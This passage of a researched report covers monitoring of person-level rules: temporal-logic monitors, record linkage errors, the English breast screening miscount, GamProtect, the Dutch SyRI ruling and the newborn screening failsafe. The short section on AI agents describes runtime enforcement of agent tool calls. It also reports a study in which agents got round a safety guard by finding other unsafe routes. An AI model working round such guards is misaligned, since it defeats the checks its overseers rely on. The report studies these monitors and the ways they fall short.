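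The agency could hold events for a few days before processing them, which delays every alert, or rerun the monitor each night on the corrected log. Some monitors accept events in any order. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) compared an early one with MonPoly on three rules that both could express, and MonPoly was up to a thousand times faster. The early monitor was an unoptimised prototype, so the comparison doesn't settle how much slower such monitors have to be. *POLÍMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) presents a later tool that also accepts late events but supports only a weak form of the quantification that person-level rules need.

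MonPoly reports a missed deadline only when it reads an event dated after the deadline, so if no later event is logged, it raises no alert. Adding a dummy event each midnight would fix this. Even then, the alert for a missed 14-day referral deadline would arrive on day 15, too late to prevent the delay, so a clinic would also want a warning rule at, say, day 10.

Finally, the monitor may contain a bug that hides violations affecting some people. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) verifies a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm with a computer-checked proof. *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic with Aggregations* (Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues, 2020) does the same for a monitor that can also aggregate data. These proofs guarantee that the program applies a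 formula correctly, but the formula can still be wrong.

### A limit for each person, with a proof

MonPoly reports only after the money has gone that Ana has lost too much. Data privacy research offers a cumulative limit that software can enforce in advance. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about whether any one person's data were included. Each new statistic reveals slightly more, so the data holder sets a limit on the total privacy loss, called a privacy budget. The usual accounting assumes the worst-case loss for everyone, and the data holder stops publishing statistics when that loss reaches the limit.

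Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic, in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2021), gave each person a separate account. Before answering a query, the filter calculates the loss it would cause each person. It leaves out anyone whose total would exceed the budget B:

`include person i in query t only if loss₁(i) + loss₂(i) + … + lossₜ(i) ≤ B`

They proved that the whole series of answers then stays within the budget for everyone, even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The loss is a Rényi divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers change when one person's data are removed. For a sum with normally distributed noise, the loss for a person who contributes the value x is αx²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and α sets how heavily the measure weighs unlikely but revealing answers.

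With α = 2 and σ = 10, the loss is x²/100. If the budget is 1, a person who contributes 5 to each sum has a loss of 0.25 per query and can take part in four queries, while someone who contributes 1 has a loss of 0.01 and can take part in a hundred. If 5 is the largest value allowed, worst-case accounting would limit both to four queries.

The proof covers only answers that pass through the filter, so a second organisation that publishes statistics about the same people could push a person's total loss over the limit. The accounts also depend on private data, so publishing them could reveal some of it. Still, the method shows that a program can guarantee a cumulative limit for each person if it controls every event that adds to the total. A benefits agency would have that control only if the court and the landlord had to request each deduction through it.

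### States with no way back

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), searched for the last of the five forms in the hospital records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They defined a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They also proved a condition for choosing treatments safely. If a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability at least λ, it should be chosen with probability at most 1 − λ, so a treatment that is certain to lead to one should never be chosen.

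To estimate these probabilities, the researchers trained one neural network to predict death and another to predict recovery, both assuming the best possible treatment from then on. In a dead-end, the predicted chance of death is 100% and the predicted chance of recovery is zero, so each network can be used to check the other. They found apparent dead-ends in the data, and differences between the treatments their requirement allowed and those that patients had received.

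This was a retrospective analysis, and no doctor used the system to treat these patients. Hospital records can't show what would have happened under treatments nobody tried. A state might look hopeless because doctors usually stopped active treatment when patients reached it.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extended the method by estimating the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average. This gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models, with a piece of text as the trajectory instead of a patient's illness. Its method steers a model away from words likely to lead to a toxic passage.

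### Rules for AI agents

Tools for enforcing temporal rules on AI agents also mostly track the agent's actions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, which checks an agent's calls to software tools before they run. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another, and can restrict the details of a call. For example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C blocks it and has the model generate another.

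On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. These strong results measure only compliance with the rules as written.

Agent-C's "for all" rules range over the details of one agent's calls, not over everyone the service affects. A customer the agent never deals with doesn't appear in its record. A rule that one call must follow another also covers only that agent's run, but a patient's 14 days continue after the conversation ends.

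Still, Agent-C can query outside data before allowing a call. If a hospital gave it a function that returned a patient's total dose from every source, Agent-C could probably enforce the daily limit for any order the agent placed.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety for LLM agents. It defines a safety property over the sequence of actions and states in one agent's plan. In the studies reviewed, the guarantees from runtime monitoring covered only single steps or short horizons. In one study of customer-service agents, a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. These results differ sharply from Agent-C's. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as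 very low.

They identify writing the specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, and Kamath and his co-authors report that leading models can translate plain-language rules into Agent-C's notation. But if the English rule is wrong, an accurate translation of it will be wrong too.

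### The English breast screening affair

On 2 May 2018, England's health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had missed their final invitation to breast screening since 2009. He blamed a computer algorithm. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which the government commissioned, later found that about 5,000 women had not received an invitation they were due, and that most of the rest had been counted because of one sentence in a contract document.

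The programme began in 1988. Mobile screening units visit most areas every three years and invite women in batches, usually by doctor's practice. The computer systems selected women by year of birth, inviting those who would turn 50 to 70 that calendar year. A woman received her last invitation in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70, depending on where the three-year cycle fell. About one woman in six was still 67 at the time because her last invitation came before her 68th birthday. Each woman should have received at least seven invitations.

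Until 2013, no national document defined these ages precisely. That November, a new service specification required units to invite women again within 36 months of their last screening, "until they reach the age of 71". None of the organisations responsible could later explain how the document had been approved. The Independent Breast Screening Review found no ministerial decision, no change to the software and no instruction to the screening units. The units' letters still said that women would not be invited automatically if they would be 70 or over in three years' time.

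People who knew how the system worked explained it several times. In March 2017, a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software ignored the month of birth, and the supplier confirmed that this was the original design. In early 2018, Public Health England (PHE), the agency that supported the programme, found that many women were not being invited in the three years before their 71st birthday. PHE first suspected the software for AgeX, a trial that offered extra screening to randomly selected batches of women outside the usual ages. The trial's researchers replied that the software matched the way the programme ran, and PHE's own quality lead pointed out that women were selected by year of birth. PHE took legal advice and kept to the 2013 sentence.

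The figure of 450,000 was the highest estimate available and included women who had moved or died. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019), the estimate fell to 174,000 in June and later to 122,000. By then PHE had written to about 196,000 women.

| Women PHE contacted | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Wrongly on the list, as PHE later found | 74,000 |
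| Missed an invitation only under the 2013 sentence | 117,000 |
| Missed an invitation under the programme's usual rules | 5,000 |

About 55,000 of the 117,000 had their last invitation before November 2010, so their next one would have been due before anyone had written the sentence. The review concluded that PHE had wrongly told 129,000 women they might have missed a screening.

PHE's own investigation (2018) described the affair as a failure to offer over 120,000 women a screening that the specification required. PHE and the review disagree about which text defined the requirement. PHE's position has some basis, because the specification was public and formed part of the annual agreement between the health department and NHS England. The review's reading seems stronger, since nobody had decided to change the policy and the letters told women something different from the specification.

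The false alarms also caused distress and extra work. In a survey of women PHE had contacted, about a fifth of the 2,496 who replied said they had not been concerned, but many felt anxious, angry or let down. Screening units, which learned of the problem on the day of the announcement, worked evenings and weekends to see everyone.

### One woman's dates

Joan is an invented woman born on 15 October 1947. Her screening unit invites her every three years from 1997, and she attends her seventh screening on 1 March 2015, aged 67. The unit returns to her area on 1 March 2018. She is 70 that day and will turn 71 in October.

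Under the 2013 sentence, the unit must invite her, because 36 months have passed and she hasn't reached 71. The software leaves her out because she turns 71 during 2018. Only the AgeX trial might bring her an invitation, if it happens to select her batch. The two rules differ in a single event:

`2013 sentence: ALWAYS ∀w: screened(w) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY(0, 36 months] (invited(w) OR 71st_birthday(w))`

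`Programme: ALWAYS ∀w: screened(w) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY(0, 36 months] (invited(w) OR start_of_year_she_turns_71(w))`

Joan's 36 months end on 1 March 2018. The year she turns 71 starts on 1 January, inside that period, so the programme's rule is satisfied. Her birthday on 15 October falls outside it, so the 2013 sentence is violated.

A monitor using the programme's rule can still find real mistakes. The review describes a woman born on 15 December 1945 who was due for screening on 1 December 2015, aged 69. If staff entered 2016 as the batch date, the software treated her as too old and might exclude her. If her previous screening was on 1 December 2012, her 36 months would end a month before the start of the year in which she turned 71, so the monitor would flag her. It could have flagged many of the 5,000 in the same way without flagging Joan.

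### Checks that would have exposed the mismatch

The easiest check would have been to show Joan's dates to a screening unit in 2013 and ask whether it would invite her in 2018. Staff would probably have said no, and whoever wrote the specification would have had to explain why its wording meant she would be invited. Reading her standard letter would have raised the same question.

The sentence could also have been tested on invented dates. Twelve birth months, twelve invitation months and three positions in the cycle give 432 cases, and about a sixth of them violate the sentence even when every unit does its job perfectly. Checking it against one unit's past records should have given a similar result. When a well-established service fails one person in six under a new rule, the rule needs checking before anyone announces a failure.

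National performance figures were a poor substitute for auditing individual histories. They measured the share of women aged 50 to 70 who had been screened, without specifying whether "70" ended at the 70th or the 71st birthday. NHS England told the National Audit Office that these figures were unlikely to reveal omissions even on this scale. An audit of individual histories can detect much smaller omissions. Scotland carried out such an audit after the English announcement and found 1,762 women who had missed out on their final invitation because delays had built up over several rounds.

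A start date in the formula would have kept PHE from applying the 2013 sentence to women whose last invitation was due in 2009. Before contacting anyone, PHE could also have drawn a few hundred names from its list, read each woman's full history and recorded why she was on the list. Of the 196,000 women listed, 74,000 were wrongly included, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about 75 of them.

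None of these checks could determine when screening should stop. PHE found that some women had been invited from age 49 to 67 and others from age 52 to 70, and it was unclear whether the evidence favoured either range. In September 2018, PHE changed the trial's software to use exact dates of birth, and the trial's researchers had to amend their protocol to match.

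## Joining records across systems within the limits of privacy

Ana's £200 limit works only if the deductions made by the benefits agency, the court and the landlord can all be matched to her. The three probably use different reference numbers for her, and one of them may have misspelt her name. Before a monitor can check her history, somebody has to work out which records are hers, a task called record linkage. They then have to convert the events to a common format and put them in the right order.

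### Matching people without a shared number

The easiest way to join records is with a shared identifier, such as a national health number that every system stores. Without one, software has to compare details such as names, birth dates and addresses, which may be outdated or mistyped. Requiring every detail to match would miss people who had moved house, so many systems estimate the probability that two records belong to the same person.

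The best-known method comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. It adds points for each detail on which two records agree and subtracts points for each one on which they differ. Let m be the chance that a detail agrees when both records belong to one person, and u the chance that it agrees when they belong to two different people:

`points if the detail agrees = log₂(m / u)`

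`points if it differs = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))`

Each point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. This table uses invented but plausible chances.

| Detail | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 95% | 1% | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Surname | 95% | 1% | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 97% | 0.005% | +14.2 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 99% | 50% | +1.0 | −5.6 |
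| Postcode | 80% | 0.05% | +10.6 | −2.3 |

Suppose Ana marries, takes a new surname and moves. Her old and new records differ in surname and postcode but agree on everything else, so they score 15.2 points. The records of Tim and Tom, twins who live together, differ only in first name and score 28.1.

In a register of a million people, a record picked at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the right one, so a pair needs about 20 points to reach even odds. The software would therefore calculate odds of about 27 to 1 against Ana's two records belonging to one person, and nearly 300 to 1 in favour of Tim and Tom being the same boy. No cut-off score can link Ana's records and keep the twins' records separate. The method goes wrong because it treats the details as independent. It counts the twins' shared surname, birthday and postcode as three separate coincidences, although they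 share all three because they are twins.

Real systems reduce such errors by comparing more details, such as phone numbers, and by sending doubtful pairs to a clerk.

### Measured error rates

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found duplicates among 5% to 10% of hospital electronic records and that human error at registration caused up to 92% of them. The study tested a version of the Fellegi–Sunter method on four sets of records from Indiana, using 62,000 manually reviewed pairs. The reviewers had complete reference data but still disagreed on 3.9% of pairs.

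Depending on the data source and the age group, the program found between 70% and 97% of the true matches, and more than 88% of the matches it declared were correct. It found the smallest share of true matches when linking patients to federal death records. These rates are for sampled pairs of records, so they don't translate directly into a share of patients.

Accuracy also fell when details were missing or contradictory, so a monitor will probably work worst for people whose records are already poor. It is unclear how much accuracy differs between racial groups, because the lowest share of true matches found for any group is 85% in the paper's abstract but 58% in its results section.

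Linkage misses far fewer people when both systems record the same identification number for each person. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of linkage level on inferences from big data analyses*, linked South Korea's cancer registry to its health insurance claims in two ways. Linking by name, birth date and sex missed 263,080 of 916,854 patients (28.7%) and matched 1,730 (0.2%) to the wrong person. Linking by national registration number missed only 2,455 (0.3%).

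The missing patients differed systematically from those who were linked. In the data linked by number, 56.6% of the breast cancer patients studied had had a bone density test, compared with 39.5% in the data linked by name. Anyone using the name-linked data to check whether patients were getting this test would have thought the service much worse than it was.

Even a national patient number can be wrong. In *Gold Standard Identifiers within Linkage*, Edwards, Zamani and Thompson examined NHS numbers in 18.9 million Welsh records and wrote that users need to consider merging or splitting some of them. England's health service has a program that looks for a patient's NHS number in several steps. According to NHS Digital's *Master Person Service*, a record that the program can't match receives a random, single-use identifier. A monitor would treat that record as a new person with a single event,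 so the event would never count towards the real patient's total.

### Five links at 99%

Suppose a monitor draws on five systems, and the link to each is correct for 99% of people. If the errors are independent, the share of people with a complete history is:

`0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951, or 95.1%`

Among a million people, about 49,000 would have at least one system's records missing or wrong. With ten systems, the share with a complete history falls to 90.4%. With five links, 98.5% of people would have nothing missing if each link were as good as linkage by Korea's national number, but only 18% would if each were as poor as Korea's linkage by name.

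Linking errors are rarely independent, because a name that one system misspells is likely to cause errors in the others. If all five links fail for the same 1% of people, the other 99% have a complete history, which is more than if the errors were independent. But the 1% have no linked history, so the monitor can't protect them. A team should therefore report how many people have all their links and how many have none, as well as the accuracy of each link.

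### How a wrong link changes an alert

A missed link makes a person's total too low, while a false merge makes it too high. Suppose the court files Ana's second £120 deduction under "Anna", with a separate identifier. The monitor then counts two people who have each lost £120 and raises no alert, although Ana has lost £240. If instead Ana and Ben share one identifier by mistake, the monitor adds her £120 on day 1 to his £150 on day 10. The total of £270 triggers an alert, although neither person has passed the limit.

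With a deadline, the effects are reversed. If a clinic books a referred patient under another identifier, the missed link produces a false alarm about someone who already has an appointment. A false merge can hide a real delay. The 14-day referral rule makes an exception for patients who die, so if the software merges a living patient's record with that of someone who died that week, the rule is satisfied and nobody is alerted that she is still waiting.

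Treating a patient based on someone else's record can be fatal. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because someone had opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order. A false merge of two patients' records could show the wrong order to everyone who opened the correct record.

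A missed link can also make it seem that an event never happened. Statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics worried that if vaccination staff had recorded someone's NHS number wrongly, that person would count as unvaccinated. O'Dair, Cummins and Huck (2024), in *Improving and re-developing the Clerical Resolution Online Widget (CROW)*, compared the linkage by NHS number with one based on personal details and concluded that the NHS number linkage was valid.

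One way to handle doubtful links is to run the monitor twice, once with only the near-certain links and once with the doubtful ones included. If Ana exceeds £200 only in the second run, a clerk should check whether Ana and "Anna" are the same person before anyone contacts her. These checks take staff time, but only for links that could change an outcome.

### A common format and clocks that agree

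Linked records are still hard to combine if one system stores "1 tablet" and another "500 mg". A common event format would need at least the person, what happened, the amount and its unit, when it happened, when someone recorded it, and which system the record came from. A cancellation also has to identify the event it cancels, or the monitor will count a dose that nobody gave.

Clock errors matter because many rules depend on short gaps between events. Suppose a patient must wait at least four hours between doses, and the clock on an intensive-care pump is 40 minutes slow. The pump logs a dose at 08:00 that the patient received at 08:40. If the ward gives the next dose at 12:00, the records show a gap of four hours, but the true gap is 3 hours 20 minutes. Regularly comparing every clock with one reference would expose the error. Storing the time zone with each event would prevent similar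 errors between systems set to different time zones.

Time can also help identify the person. *Aggregating Pre‐Hospital and In‐Hospital Databases of Trauma Patients* describes matching ambulance and hospital records by name, age and sex, but only if their times are within 24 hours of each other. A wrong date in either system could rule out the correct match.

### One event, several owners

Many events concern more than one person or thing. A travel payment may go to a whole household, and a blood test belongs to both a patient and a laboratory order. Ordinary event logs link each event to only one person or thing, called its "case". An object-centric event log can link each event to any number of objects of different types, so one event can belong to a patient, a household and an order.

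Imagine that Mary and her son Tom attend the same clinic, and its log holds four events:

- On Monday, the clinic pays their household £60 for travel.
- On Tuesday, a doctor orders a blood test for Tom.
- On Wednesday, the doctor orders one for Mary.
- On Friday, the laboratory reports Mary's result.

To use software that expects one owner per event, the clinic has to "flatten" the log to a single type of object. Flattening copies an event once for each object of that type and drops any event that has none.

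| Log organised by | Entries | What goes wrong | Effect on a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 4 | Nothing | Tom's missing result is visible |
| Patient | 5 | The payment appears twice | The clinic seems to have paid £120 |
| Household | 4 | Mary's result seems to follow from Tom's test | Tom's missing result can go unnoticed |
| Order | 3 | The payment disappears | The clinic seems to have paid nothing |

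van der Aalst and Berti (2020), in *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets*, call these faults convergence (duplicated events), divergence (events that wrongly seem connected) and deficiency (lost events). In one of their examples, eight events concern two orders, five items and two delivery routes. The log shrinks to four events when flattened to orders or to routes, and grows to 20 when flattened to items.

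These faults can produce false alerts. *Monitoring Constraints in Business Processes Using Object-Centric Constraint Graphs* (Park and van der Aalst, 2022) gives the example of an order for two items. In the log flattened to orders, an invoice comes straight after a worker picks one of the items, which breaks a rule about what may follow picking. But the invoice concerns the order. In each item's own history, packing comes straight after picking, so no item broke the rule.

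Both papers deal with business processes such as orders and purchases, and neither tests whether object-centric logs protect people. Their practical lesson is that a person-level monitor should keep the original log and give each event a permanent number. The monitor can still produce a separate history for Mary, but anyone adding up the clinic's payments can see that her £60 and Tom's £60 are the same event.

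### The surveillance objection

Joined records of people's illnesses, debts and families can also be used to monitor them. An agency that can search these records for children who lost coverage by mistake can just as easily search them for parents who received too much, and the second search may save it money. A single data breach would expose all the joined records. An error that used to affect one account could now affect all of a person's accounts. People who expect to be watched may also avoid the services meant to protect them.

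Companies can misuse what they know about vulnerable customers even without sharing it. According to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025), a judge condemned a betting firm's use of data about a problem gambler who had received 1,300 emails in two years. Records of the gambler's troubles from other systems might have given the firm more to exploit.

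The reply is that keeping records separate also harms people, and nobody notices the harm. The family in the Medicaid example was better off if somebody compared Susie's coverage with her family's income. But this reply justifies joining records only as far as is needed to prevent the particular harm. Britain's attempt to protect gamblers across companies shows how much information a scheme can leave out, and what it misses as a result.

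### GamProtect

In February 2020, Britain's Gambling Commission challenged online gambling companies to build a "single customer view" of each person's gambling across all of them. The Commission's *An update on the Single Customer View industry challenge* (2021) reports that online gamblers hold an average of three accounts, and many younger gamblers hold more. Someone who loses £300 with each of three companies has lost £900, but each company knows about only £300.

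The plan required companies to share sensitive data with their competitors, so the Commission took it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO has a "sandbox", a free service that advises organisations on new uses of personal data. In October 2021, the ICO concluded that the sharing might be lawful, but it had reviewed only a concept. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, entered the sandbox with six gambling companies in February 2022.

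The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) describes three possible versions. One would share the names of customers who had excluded themselves from a site. Another would score every customer's behaviour and share which customers were at high risk. The companies chose to start with the third, in which one operator closes a customer's account because of something the customer has said, and the other operators then close that customer's accounts with them.

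The list of statements that trigger a closure became shorter during the work. The companies dropped gambling debts and damage to work or family life, which left five triggers:

- having a gambling problem or addiction
- seeking support or treatment for it
- intending to harm oneself or someone else
- having a medical condition that means one shouldn't gamble
- wanting to stop forever because of gambling problems

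Once staff confirm such a statement, the operator shares the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and mobile number. The other operators check their own customers for a match, close any matching account for five years and tell the customer by email. They don't receive the customer's betting history or, normally, the customer's reason, although the ICO later saw information suggesting that they might receive the reason if the original operator left the scheme.

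The ICO considered the companies' "legitimate interests" likely to be an appropriate legal basis, but it rejected the trade body's view that the shared details were not health data. A name and postcode reveal little on their own, but sharing them through GamProtect implies that the person has a serious gambling problem. The ICO therefore told the companies to apply the stricter rules for health data.

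It ended the work in late 2022, before any test with real customers, partly because the companies still had compliance risks to address. They had not justified the retention periods proposed in their draft policy, and their privacy notice did not adequately explain why the scheme might share someone's data or what could happen as a result. The companies later said they had dealt with the risks when they reported to the ICO, which did not check.

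GamProtect went live in April 2023 with Flutter, Entain, bet365 and William Hill, and opened to all operators in September 2024. By then it had registered 5,527 people. At the opening, the Commission's Tim Miller said that 88% of them had been matched by at least one operator and 66% by at least two (Miller (2024), in *GamProtect Launch Event*). The figures don't show whether the other 12%, about 660 people, had no other account or had one that the matching missed.

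By the end of 2024, seven operators had joined and the scheme was protecting almost 7,000 people, according to the annual review of GAMSTOP, whose staff run it alongside the national self-exclusion scheme for gambling sites. The number of people registered with GamProtect had reached 12,778 by 20 March 2026, according to *GamProtect*, the Gambling Commission's reply to a freedom of information request.

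It's harder to tell how well the scheme works. The Gambling Commission has no count of the gambling attempts GamProtect has blocked. It also would not confirm or deny having figures on registered people who still managed to gamble, saying this could harm its regulatory work. People contacted it about the scheme seven times in the year to March 2026, but that is weak evidence of how often the scheme fails. The published figures don't show whether registered people lost less money or recovered.

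Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* reports, from GamProtect's privacy notice, that operators can match a person for five years, extendable to 35, after which the record is archived for seven years. Someone who asked for help at 25 could therefore still be in the archive at 66.

Before GamProtect took shape, the consultancy Regulus Partners criticized the idea in SBC News' *Winning post digging in the sandbox of privacy* (2021), comparing it to telling a pub landlord how much a customer drinks elsewhere. It warned that operators might use the data to restrict successful gamblers, that the scheme might expand to casinos and bingo clubs, and that people who disliked it would move to illegal sites. It cited a survey in which about 5% of more engaged customers already used such sites.

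GamProtect avoids some of these problems because it shares no betting history and affects only people who have disclosed a serious problem. Racing Post's *New scheme to prevent gambling-related harm* reports that its chairman, Kane Purdy, denied it was a first step towards a national database of gamblers. But the concern about expansion is reasonable, because Miller said at the same event that GamProtect could later include other serious markers of harm, and that the government might make a scheme compulsory if too few operators joined.

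Miller also said that GamProtect gives operators a more holistic view of the risk to their customers, which is true for people who tell someone they are in trouble. A customer who loses £300 with each of three companies and tells no one would not trigger it, although this is the kind of case that motivated the original challenge.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

The Netherlands went much further with System Risk Indication (SyRI), a government system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Legislation from 2014 let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, education, debts and benefits. Software compared the combined data with a secret risk model and flagged people for possible investigation. The law did not require the government to tell people that it had analysed their data or flagged them.

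Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough for such a serious intrusion. The state said SyRI did not use self-learning software, but the court could not check this because the state had not disclosed the risk model.

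The court also saw a risk of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in areas it considered problem districts. The court didn't find that SyRI had discriminated, and it didn't ban joining records in general. The government didn't appeal.

GamProtect differs from SyRI in ways that matter under this reasoning. It shares a few contact details about people who have themselves reported a problem, the companies tell them by email, and they can ask to leave. SyRI searched for wrongdoing among people who did not know they were being examined. However, GamProtect may keep people's data for much longer than SyRI, whose legislation limited risk reports to two years in its register.

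A person-level safety monitor could resemble either. A system that joins benefits, tax and housing records to find children without health insurance needs much of the data that SyRI used, even though it is looking for people to help. If its rules are secret or people can't find out that it has flagged them, good intentions would probably not satisfy the Dutch court.

### Limits on purpose and on automated decisions

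Under the principle of purpose limitation in European and British law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Racing Post's *Privacy watchdog backs plans allowing financial data to be shared* reports that the ICO said commercial use of data from separate plans for financial checks on gamblers would be "strictly outside of the purposes" of sharing them. The principle constrains governments less, because a parliament can authorise new purposes by law, as the Dutch parliament did for SyRI.

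Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a monitor if staff almost always follow its alerts, even if a person signs off on each one.

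Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept stricter rules for health data. Software may use health data to make a significant decision alone if the person explicitly consents. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. If an operator's software closed accounts because of a GamProtect match, with no meaningful human involvement, the operator might have to meet this test.

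The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which organisations can rely on without the usual weighing of their interests against the individual's. The list includes preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, so it could make some person-level monitoring easier to justify. However, an organisation that relies on this list can't use software alone to make a significant decision about someone.

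### Sharing less

The least intrusive design depends on the harm. This table compares four ways to protect a gambler who uses several companies.

| Design | What others receive | Whom it can protect | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared history | Every bet | Anyone whose combined losses are too high | People who gamble outside the scheme |
| Shared flag | Contact details and a closure | People whom one company has identified | People who never disclose a problem |
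| Hidden sum | Only the total | Anyone whose combined losses are too high | People whose accounts don't match |
| Check on the person's device | Nothing | People who install the software | People who use another device |

A flag also limits whose data operators share. A shared history would have to cover every customer, including those who have never had a problem. With GamProtect, the other operators receive only the flagged person's details, which they compare with their own customer lists.

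The ICO suggested that GamProtect consider secure multiparty computation, a set of methods that lets organisations calculate a joint result, such as a customer's total loss, without revealing their own data. In a simple version with three companies, each company splits the customer's loss into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Customer's loss |
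|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by A | 120 | 500 | −320 | £300 |
| Split by B | −90 | 60 | 280 | £250 |
| Split by C | 410 | −200 | −60 | £150 |
| Sum | 440 | 360 | −100 | £700 |

Each company adds the numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the customer's total loss of £700, but A never learns that the customer lost £250 through B. A can still subtract its own £300 and find that the customer lost £400 elsewhere. More complex versions reveal only whether the total exceeds a limit. Real systems also draw the random numbers from a much larger range.

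This approach could have identified the customer who loses £300 with each of three companies. But the companies would still have to establish that the three accounts belong to the same person, and they would sometimes get this wrong. They would also need to run the calculation for everyone with several accounts, including people who gamble comfortably within their means. If the total was too high, somebody would have to contact the customer, who would then learn that the companies had been comparing accounts.

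Individual privacy accounting, which limits what published statistics can reveal about each person, is little help here because an alert has to identify someone.

### Deleting, logging and correcting

A rule's time window suggests how long a monitor needs to keep its data. Checking Ana's limit requires 30 days of deductions, so the monitor can delete older entries even if the agency keeps its accounts longer. Checking the breast screening rule requires at least 36 months of data. Investigating an old failure may require several years of records, but those can stay in the original systems until someone has a reason to join them.

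Other laws sometimes require longer retention. Gamban sells software that blocks gambling sites on a customer's devices. According to its *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, it keeps payment records for six years because tax and contract law require it.

An access log records who opened someone's history and when. It can't prevent misuse, and it is useless if nobody reads it, but a monitor can check it like any other set of events. For example, a team could require that staff open a person's joined history only within seven days of an alert about her or a request from her:

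`ALWAYS ∀u, p: opened(u, p) IMPLIES ONCE[0, 7 days] (alert(p) OR request(p))`

Here u is the member of staff. The rule would catch a clerk who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, unless the neighbour had a recent alert.

Finally, people need to be able to see and correct their records. The GDPR gives them both rights, with some exceptions. Corrections also improve the monitor, because Mary is a more reliable source than any matching program on whether she had a blood test on Wednesday. By September 2024, 163 people had left GamProtect through its redress process, about 3% of those registered. The figure doesn't show how many had been added by mistake.

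When people are allowed to see their records, a false merge can show them someone else's. If the software has merged Tim's record with his brother Tom's, showing Tim his history also shows him Tom's illnesses. Staff should therefore check doubtful links before they release a record. People also can't correct a history they don't know about, so the organisation has to tell them it exists.

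## Monitoring a care pathway

Joined records protect people only if something reads them in time for somebody to act. In England, a monitor called the Newborn Blood Spot Failsafe Solution (NBSFS) does this for newborn babies, using fixed rules and no AI. In screening, a failsafe is a second, independent check that finds people for whom the normal process has failed.

The normal process starts with a heel prick, usually on day 5 after birth. A midwife collects drops of blood on a card, and a laboratory tests them for rare conditions in which early treatment can prevent disability or death. The national coverage measure in *Newborn blood spot screening standards* is the share of eligible babies who have a conclusive result for phenylketonuria (PKU), one of these conditions, recorded by 17 days of age.

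### From birth notification to red flag

The *NBSFS user guide* describes how the failsafe follows each baby:

1. The midwife notifies the birth, which creates the baby's NHS number.
2. The failsafe opens a record under that number and assigns it to a maternity site, using the mother's postcode or her doctor's practice.
3. The laboratory uploads the outcome after testing the card.
4. On day 12, the record turns amber on the site's tracking page if the laboratory has received no card or needs a repeat sample.
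5. On day 17, the record turns red if the problem remains.

Designated staff at each site check the page every working day. If a baby moves to another hospital, staff can transfer the record to that hospital's site.

Because the record opens at birth, the failsafe can detect that a test never happened. A laboratory's own list begins when a card arrives, so it can't include a baby whom nobody sampled. As a formula, the requirement is a deadline with a few exceptions:

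`ALWAYS ∀b: birth(b) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 17 days] (result(b) OR declined(b) OR death(b) OR left_England(b))`

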